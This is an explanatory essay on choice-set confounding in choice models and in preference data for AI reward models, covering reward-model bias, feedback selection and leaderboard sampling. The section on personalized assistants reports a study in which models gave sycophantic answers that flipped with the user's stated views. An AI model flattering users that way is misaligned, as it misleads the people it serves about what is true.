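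Pairing the best response with the worst causes a different error. Suppose rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and response A comes first 40 percent of the time and responses B, C and D 20 percent each. In a direct comparison, A beats B two times out of three. In best-and-worst pairs, it beats B four times out of five, because a good response is also unlikely to come last. How unlikely depends on the scores the developer is trying to estimate, so no fixed correction can remove the error. The order of the responses is still right, but the model exaggerates the gaps between their scores.

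With only four responses, the developer has little reason to sample. Scoring all four and fitting one logit to the choice takes about twice as much computing as scoring a pair, and it uses all the information in the rater's choice. This method still depends on IIA, which the developer can check by having other raters compare some of the same responses in pairs. If the logit holds, the win rates in these direct comparisons will match those in the pairs made from best-of-four choices, apart from chance.

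## When the options shown depend on the chooser

An analyst who samples the alternatives herself knows how likely she was to draw each one, and McFadden's correction uses those probabilities. Many datasets don't include them. An online shop shows each customer the products its software predicts she will like, and a commuter without a car can't choose to drive. In both cases the options depend on the person choosing, and a model that ignores this can give wrong estimates of people's preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues call this problem choice set confounding.

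### Cat people, dog people and a fish

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog 25 percent of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick a dog 75 percent of the time. Nobody wants a fish, so offering one doesn't change anyone's choice. But three in four cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three in four dog people also see a fish. In a population of 1,600, the choices look like this.

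| Options shown | Cat people | Dog people | Dogs chosen | Share choosing a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 75 + 225 | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 25 + 675 | 70% |
| Both groups together | 400 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 62.5% |

If everybody saw the same options, 62.5 percent would choose a dog, with or without the fish. But the share in the table rises from 50 to 70 percent when a fish is offered, and an analyst who can't tell cat people from dog people may conclude that fish make dogs more attractive. Researchers call this kind of influence a context effect. The one in the table is spurious, but real ones exist. For example, adding an inferior product to a shelf can make a similar but better one more popular.

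The observed share of option $i$ in a set $C$ is an average over the people $a$ who saw that set:

$$P(i\mid C)=\sum_a P(i\mid a,C)\,P(a\mid C).$$

The true average weights each person by $P(a)$, her share of the whole population. The two averages agree if the options shown don't depend on the person, because then $P(a\mid C)=P(a)$. They also agree if everyone has the same preferences, because then the weights don't matter. Bias can arise only when the options depend on the person and preferences differ.

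In a mixed logit, adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one, because the new option takes some probability from the others in each person's logit. But Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if the options shown depend on the chooser, people who each follow a logit can produce any pattern of choices. For each possible set, they imagine one person who sees only that set and whose utilities reproduce the pattern there. With three options there are seven possible sets, so seven such people are enough. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a real context effect from confounding, and the analyst needs to know something about the choosers.

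### Two travel surveys and a hotel site

Researchers have often used two surveys of San Francisco residents, one about commuting and one about shopping trips, to demonstrate context effects and test models of them. In the commuting survey, 1,661 people could drive alone, share a car or take transit, and 72 percent of them drove alone. Of another 829 people who could also cycle, 83 percent drove alone. No mixed logit can explain why adding cycling to the options would increase the share of people who drive alone.

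The people who prepared the surveys had worked out each traveller's options from her answers, so the options depended on the traveller by construction. They counted walking as an option if the trip was shorter than four miles, and driving if she had a licence and her household had a car. To see whether this explained the odd patterns, Tomlinson and colleagues fitted models with and without terms that let the presence of one option change the utility of another, and with and without the traveller's characteristics. They did the same for bookings on the travel site Expedia. The table shows how much each addition raised the log-likelihood.

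| What the researchers added | Trips to work | Trips to shops | Hotel bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the chooser | 883 | 343 | 1,218 |
| Context effects, without those characteristics | 85 | 96 | 2,345 |
| Context effects, after those characteristics | 20 | 29 | 2,294 |

When the models left out travellers' characteristics, the context effects in both surveys were highly significant. When the models included them, gains in fit as large as those that remained would arise by chance 8 percent of the time for work trips and 36 percent for shopping trips. The shopping gain of 29 is weaker evidence because that survey distinguishes more ways to travel, which gives the model more terms to fit to noise. The 8 percent result is compatible with a small real effect on work trips, but most of the apparent effect came from differences in which travellers had which options.

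Earlier researchers built elaborate nested logits to explain the departures from IIA in these data. An analyst can therefore infer a nest even when travellers don't regard its options as similar.

In the hotel bookings, by contrast, the context effects were almost as strong after Tomlinson and colleagues accounted for the guests' recorded characteristics, such as the number of children and the length of the stay. Either the effects are real or these characteristics are too weak a guide to people's taste in hotels. The researchers think the second explanation is very likely, so they tried another method on these data.

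### Remedies and what they assume

Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to people who saw a set that was unusual for someone like them. If the data contain $K$ different sets, a person with characteristics $x$ who saw set $C$ gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{K\,P(C\mid x)}.$$

In the pet example, a cat person had a 3/4 chance of seeing two animals, so each one who did counts as 1/(2 × 3/4), or two thirds of a person. A dog person had a 1/4 chance and counts as two people. The 300 cat people and 300 dog people who saw two animals therefore count as 200 and 600, and the share choosing a dog becomes (50 + 450)/800, or 62.5 percent. The same calculation for the larger set gives 62.5 percent.

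This weighting works if the options people saw depended only on their recorded characteristics and chance, and if everybody had some chance of seeing every set. If no cat person ever saw the fish, the analyst would have nobody to give extra weight to. The analyst usually has to estimate the probabilities of seeing each set, whereas one who drew the alternatives herself would know them.

Another remedy is to put the characteristics into the utility function, here by scoring products separately for cat people and dog people. The analyst then recovers each group's preferences directly and can average them in the right proportions. But the characteristics must now capture everything that makes people's tastes differ, and the utility formula must be correct. This is usually harder to achieve, because nobody has a complete list of what shapes a person's taste, whereas a shop's software picks products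 using a definite list of facts about the customer, which the analyst may be able to obtain. When customers find their own options by browsing, the analyst can't obtain a list of what determined those options either.

An analyst can combine the two methods and get the benefit of whichever one has its assumptions satisfied, although the estimates become noisier.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the methods on simulated choices among 20 items. As they matched the options more closely to each person's tastes, the ordinary models got better at predicting new choices from options assigned in the same way, but worse at predicting choices from random options. Testing on held-out data, a practice choice modellers are urged to adopt from machine learning, can therefore make a confounded model look better. Weighting improved the simpler models' predictions for random options.

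On the Expedia data, weighting sharply reduced the estimated importance of price in all four models. This makes sense if the site shows people hotels in the right area and of the right standard, because price is then the main thing left to choose on. In a random list, a guest would have more reason to pay extra to avoid a bad hotel. This bias makes people look more sensitive to price than they are, whereas unobserved quality makes them look less sensitive.

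The weights were rough because they came from a model of the average features of the hotels on each list. The data contain no bookings from random lists, so nobody can check the corrected coefficients. Weighting improved the log-likelihood by about 53,000, while the best and worst models differed by only about 3,500. Tomlinson and colleagues take this as a sign that the choices became more consistent with utility maximization. Some of the improvement may come simply from choices being easier to predict when a random list includes several obviously unsuitable hotels.

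An analyst who knows nothing else about the choosers can infer some of their preferences from the options they were shown. Someone whose streaming service offers her two romances probably likes romances. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped the visitors to an online shop by the products they had viewed, ignoring what they bought, and fitted a separate logit to each group. This fit the purchases much better than a mixed logit with the same number of groups. The method assumes that people and products fall into matching types, and that people are more likely to see products of their own type. It can predict new choices only for people who are already in the data.

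If the analyst treats "was offered option $j$" as a characteristic of the person, the utility of option $i$ becomes a sum of terms $\gamma_{ij}$ over the options she saw. A well-known model of context effects has the same formula. A positive $\gamma_{ij}$ could therefore reflect a context effect, where the presence of $j$ makes $i$ more attractive, or confounding, where people who are offered $j$ tend to like $i$.

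Economists had come close to the problem decades earlier. In 1977 Charles Manski and Steven Lerman studied surveys that find people through their choices, such as interviews with bus passengers at stops and drivers in car parks. If a tenth of commuters take the bus but half the interviews are with bus passengers, each passenger should count for 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each driver for 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Other economists have studied consideration sets, the options a person thinks about, which the analyst seldom observes. Economists also routinely include people's characteristics in utility functions to learn how those characteristics affect decisions. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that this sometimes removed the confounding by accident, which may be why few people noticed the confounding.

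### Questions written by the person who judges

On many chat sites, a visitor types a question, sees two answers and picks one, so her question influences which answers she compares. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how this can mislead a reward model. Medical experts ask about specialist topics and get answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model fitted to all the votes may then learn that people in general like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar believe they were the first to address such confounding in work on AI alignment.

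A reward model takes the question as input along with the answer, which solves part of the problem. If specialists keep asking the specialist questions, jargon is the right style for the answers. The score becomes misleading when a different group starts asking those questions, as when a patient copies a technical phrase from her doctor's letter and asks what it means.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a severe case with Anthropic's comparison data. Raters who judged how helpful the answers were had mostly written ordinary requests, while those who judged harmlessness had written prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for each kind of prompt under the other standard, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used to vary how closely the standard matched the type of prompt. When the match was complete, as in the original data, their reward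 models predicted judgements correctly just under 55 percent of the time on prompts normally judged by the other standard, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The models failed even though they were given the standard each rater was using, information developers often lack. Accuracy improved as the match became looser. Using separate output layers for the two standards and training the network to discard information about the type of prompt also helped. No design helped much when there was no overlap, for the same reason that weighting fails if cat people are never shown a fish.

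The experiment shows what confounding can do, but the researchers set the strength of the confounding themselves. The closest thing to a measurement in natural data comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), whose participants PRISM-X brought back. People born in 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated answers from 21 language models. The researchers sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region predicted the topic. Eleven percent of the effects were significant at a level where chance would produce about one percent. For instance, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else did.

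People's preferences also differed within clusters of nearly identical prompts. In one such cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Both conditions for confounding therefore hold in real data, although the link between person and prompt was modest, since in 84 percent of the clusters the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample would be.

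The researchers recognized this problem. If men ask more about aliens and one model answers those questions poorly, men will seem to dislike that model. They therefore ranked the models on a subset of conversations balanced between unguided chat, personal values and controversial subjects. The ranking varied with the subject and with the participants' region. The small model zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided chat, and claude-2 did the reverse. Among African participants, mistral-7b ranked seven places higher than it did overall.

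PRISM has a stronger form of confounding after the first turn. The model a participant rated highest on the first turn answered the rest of the conversation, and the participant then compared pairs of its answers. Each model's later answers were therefore judged only by people who had just preferred it. If a model writes flowery prose, its later answers are judged mostly by people who like flowery prose. Analysts can at least identify those people from the first-turn ratings that PRISM recorded.

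A developer can prevent this dependence by randomizing. For the chat product in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), raters compared two models' responses at each turn, but the developers continued the conversation with one of the two chosen at random, regardless of which the rater preferred. They also tested new versions by assigning users to them at random.

A search for studies from 2024 to 2026 found none that measured how much choice set confounding changes the scores of a reward model trained on natural comparisons. A developer could measure it by having both the person who wrote the prompt and a randomly chosen rater judge each pair of answers, then fitting a reward model to each set of judgements. A difference between the two models wouldn't be due to confounding alone, because the writer also knows better what she was asking for. Raters who share the writer's background but took no part in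 the conversation would help separate the two explanations.

### Answers tailored to the user

Personalized assistants tie the options to the chooser much more tightly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined questions that had drawn sycophantic answers from models with a profile of the user. Reversing the preference in the profile switched 94.8 percent of the answers to the opposite side.

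Suppose half of a site's users support rent control and half oppose it. Each user chooses between a neutral answer and one that argues for a side, and picks the argument 70 percent of the time if she agrees with it and 20 percent if she doesn't. If the site chooses the side at random, users pick the argument 45 percent of the time, and its logit score is 0.20 below the neutral answer's. If the site reads each user's profile and always argues for her side, users pick the argument 70 percent of the time, and its score is 0.85 above.

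If an assistant flatters each user's opinions, a reward model trained on the text but not the user profiles would learn that one-sided answers are better. That is accurate as long as the assistant keeps flattering users, but wrong for an assistant that doesn't know who is asking. Weighting the data can't fix this, because no user saw the argument against her view.

### Feedback from the few who give it

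Chat products also collect reactions such as a thumbs up. Users may all see similar answers, but only some react, so the selection happens after the answer appears. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite an example from their own earlier publication, a product that received 34 percent positive feedback although they estimated that 83 percent of its answers were good. A gap of that size would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to react as satisfied ones.

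The feedback alone isn't enough to determine this ratio, since the same counts would arise if 34 percent of the answers were good and everyone reacted equally often. Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and combine the counts with an operator's rough knowledge of how often people click each button. In simulations based on GPT-4's ratings of answers, this method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while the raw average was off by 25 to 43. Without the operator's knowledge, their methods were off by 22 to 33 points.

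Actions such as copying an answer have a similar problem. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is in the habit of copying answers of that kind. If 60 percent of users like an answer to a factual question and half of those copy it, while 80 percent like a reply in a casual chat and 5 percent of those copy it, the copying rates are 30 and 4 percent. A model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore score the factual answer higher, although fewer users like it. Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of liking an answer together with the probability of copying it if liked, and their method is unbiased if those estimates are right. They too tested it on simulated behaviour.

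Developers already train on such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that users can add to a response. Its criteria for a good signal are abundance, correlation with long-term satisfaction and a clear meaning. Hearts could meet all three criteria even if the users who send them have quite different tastes from those who don't.

### Which annotators judge which answers

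Paid annotators don't write the questions that ordinary users ask, so a developer can avoid confounding by assigning annotators to prompts at random. It is hard to tell how often developers do this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers recruit and select annotators in very different ways, and that their technical reports often give only partial reasons or none.

The choice of annotators can change the labels substantially. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared people who rated the harmfulness of prompts consistently with people who did not. The consistent group gave ratings 13 points higher on a scale of 100, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. By itself, this difference only raises the question of whose judgement should count. It becomes a source of confounding if, for example,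 the developer reserves the consistent raters for the most sensitive prompts and pools their labels with everyone else's. Weighting by recorded characteristics would do little to correct the confounding, because demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### Uneven sampling on public leaderboards

Leaderboards have a different sampling problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena and found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, and those from the smaller company Reka in at most 3.3 percent. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better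 experience.

That rule depends on the models and not on the visitor, so it doesn't cause choice set confounding. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, extra comparisons only make a model's score more precise. Pukdee and colleagues showed that uneven sampling distorts the scores only when Bradley–Terry fails, and Xing found that the site's votes depart from it only slightly.

Retiring models can do more damage, because the options shown then depend on the date. Visitors' questions change over time, and a retired model has faced only the older ones. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two tasks. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first task and 20 percent on the second, so it would win 55 percent across an equal mix. When they retired D before most of the second task's questions arrived, nearly all of D's matches came from the first task, and the ranking of all four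 models changed. By their count, the site had silently stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, while its code listed 47 as retired.

Companies could also test several unreleased versions and publish only the best, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Publishing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality even if the versions are identical. The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replies that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6 percent of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning 64 percent.

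Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. As LMArena points out, the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish whichever copy scored higher benefits from that noise, at least until enough new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.
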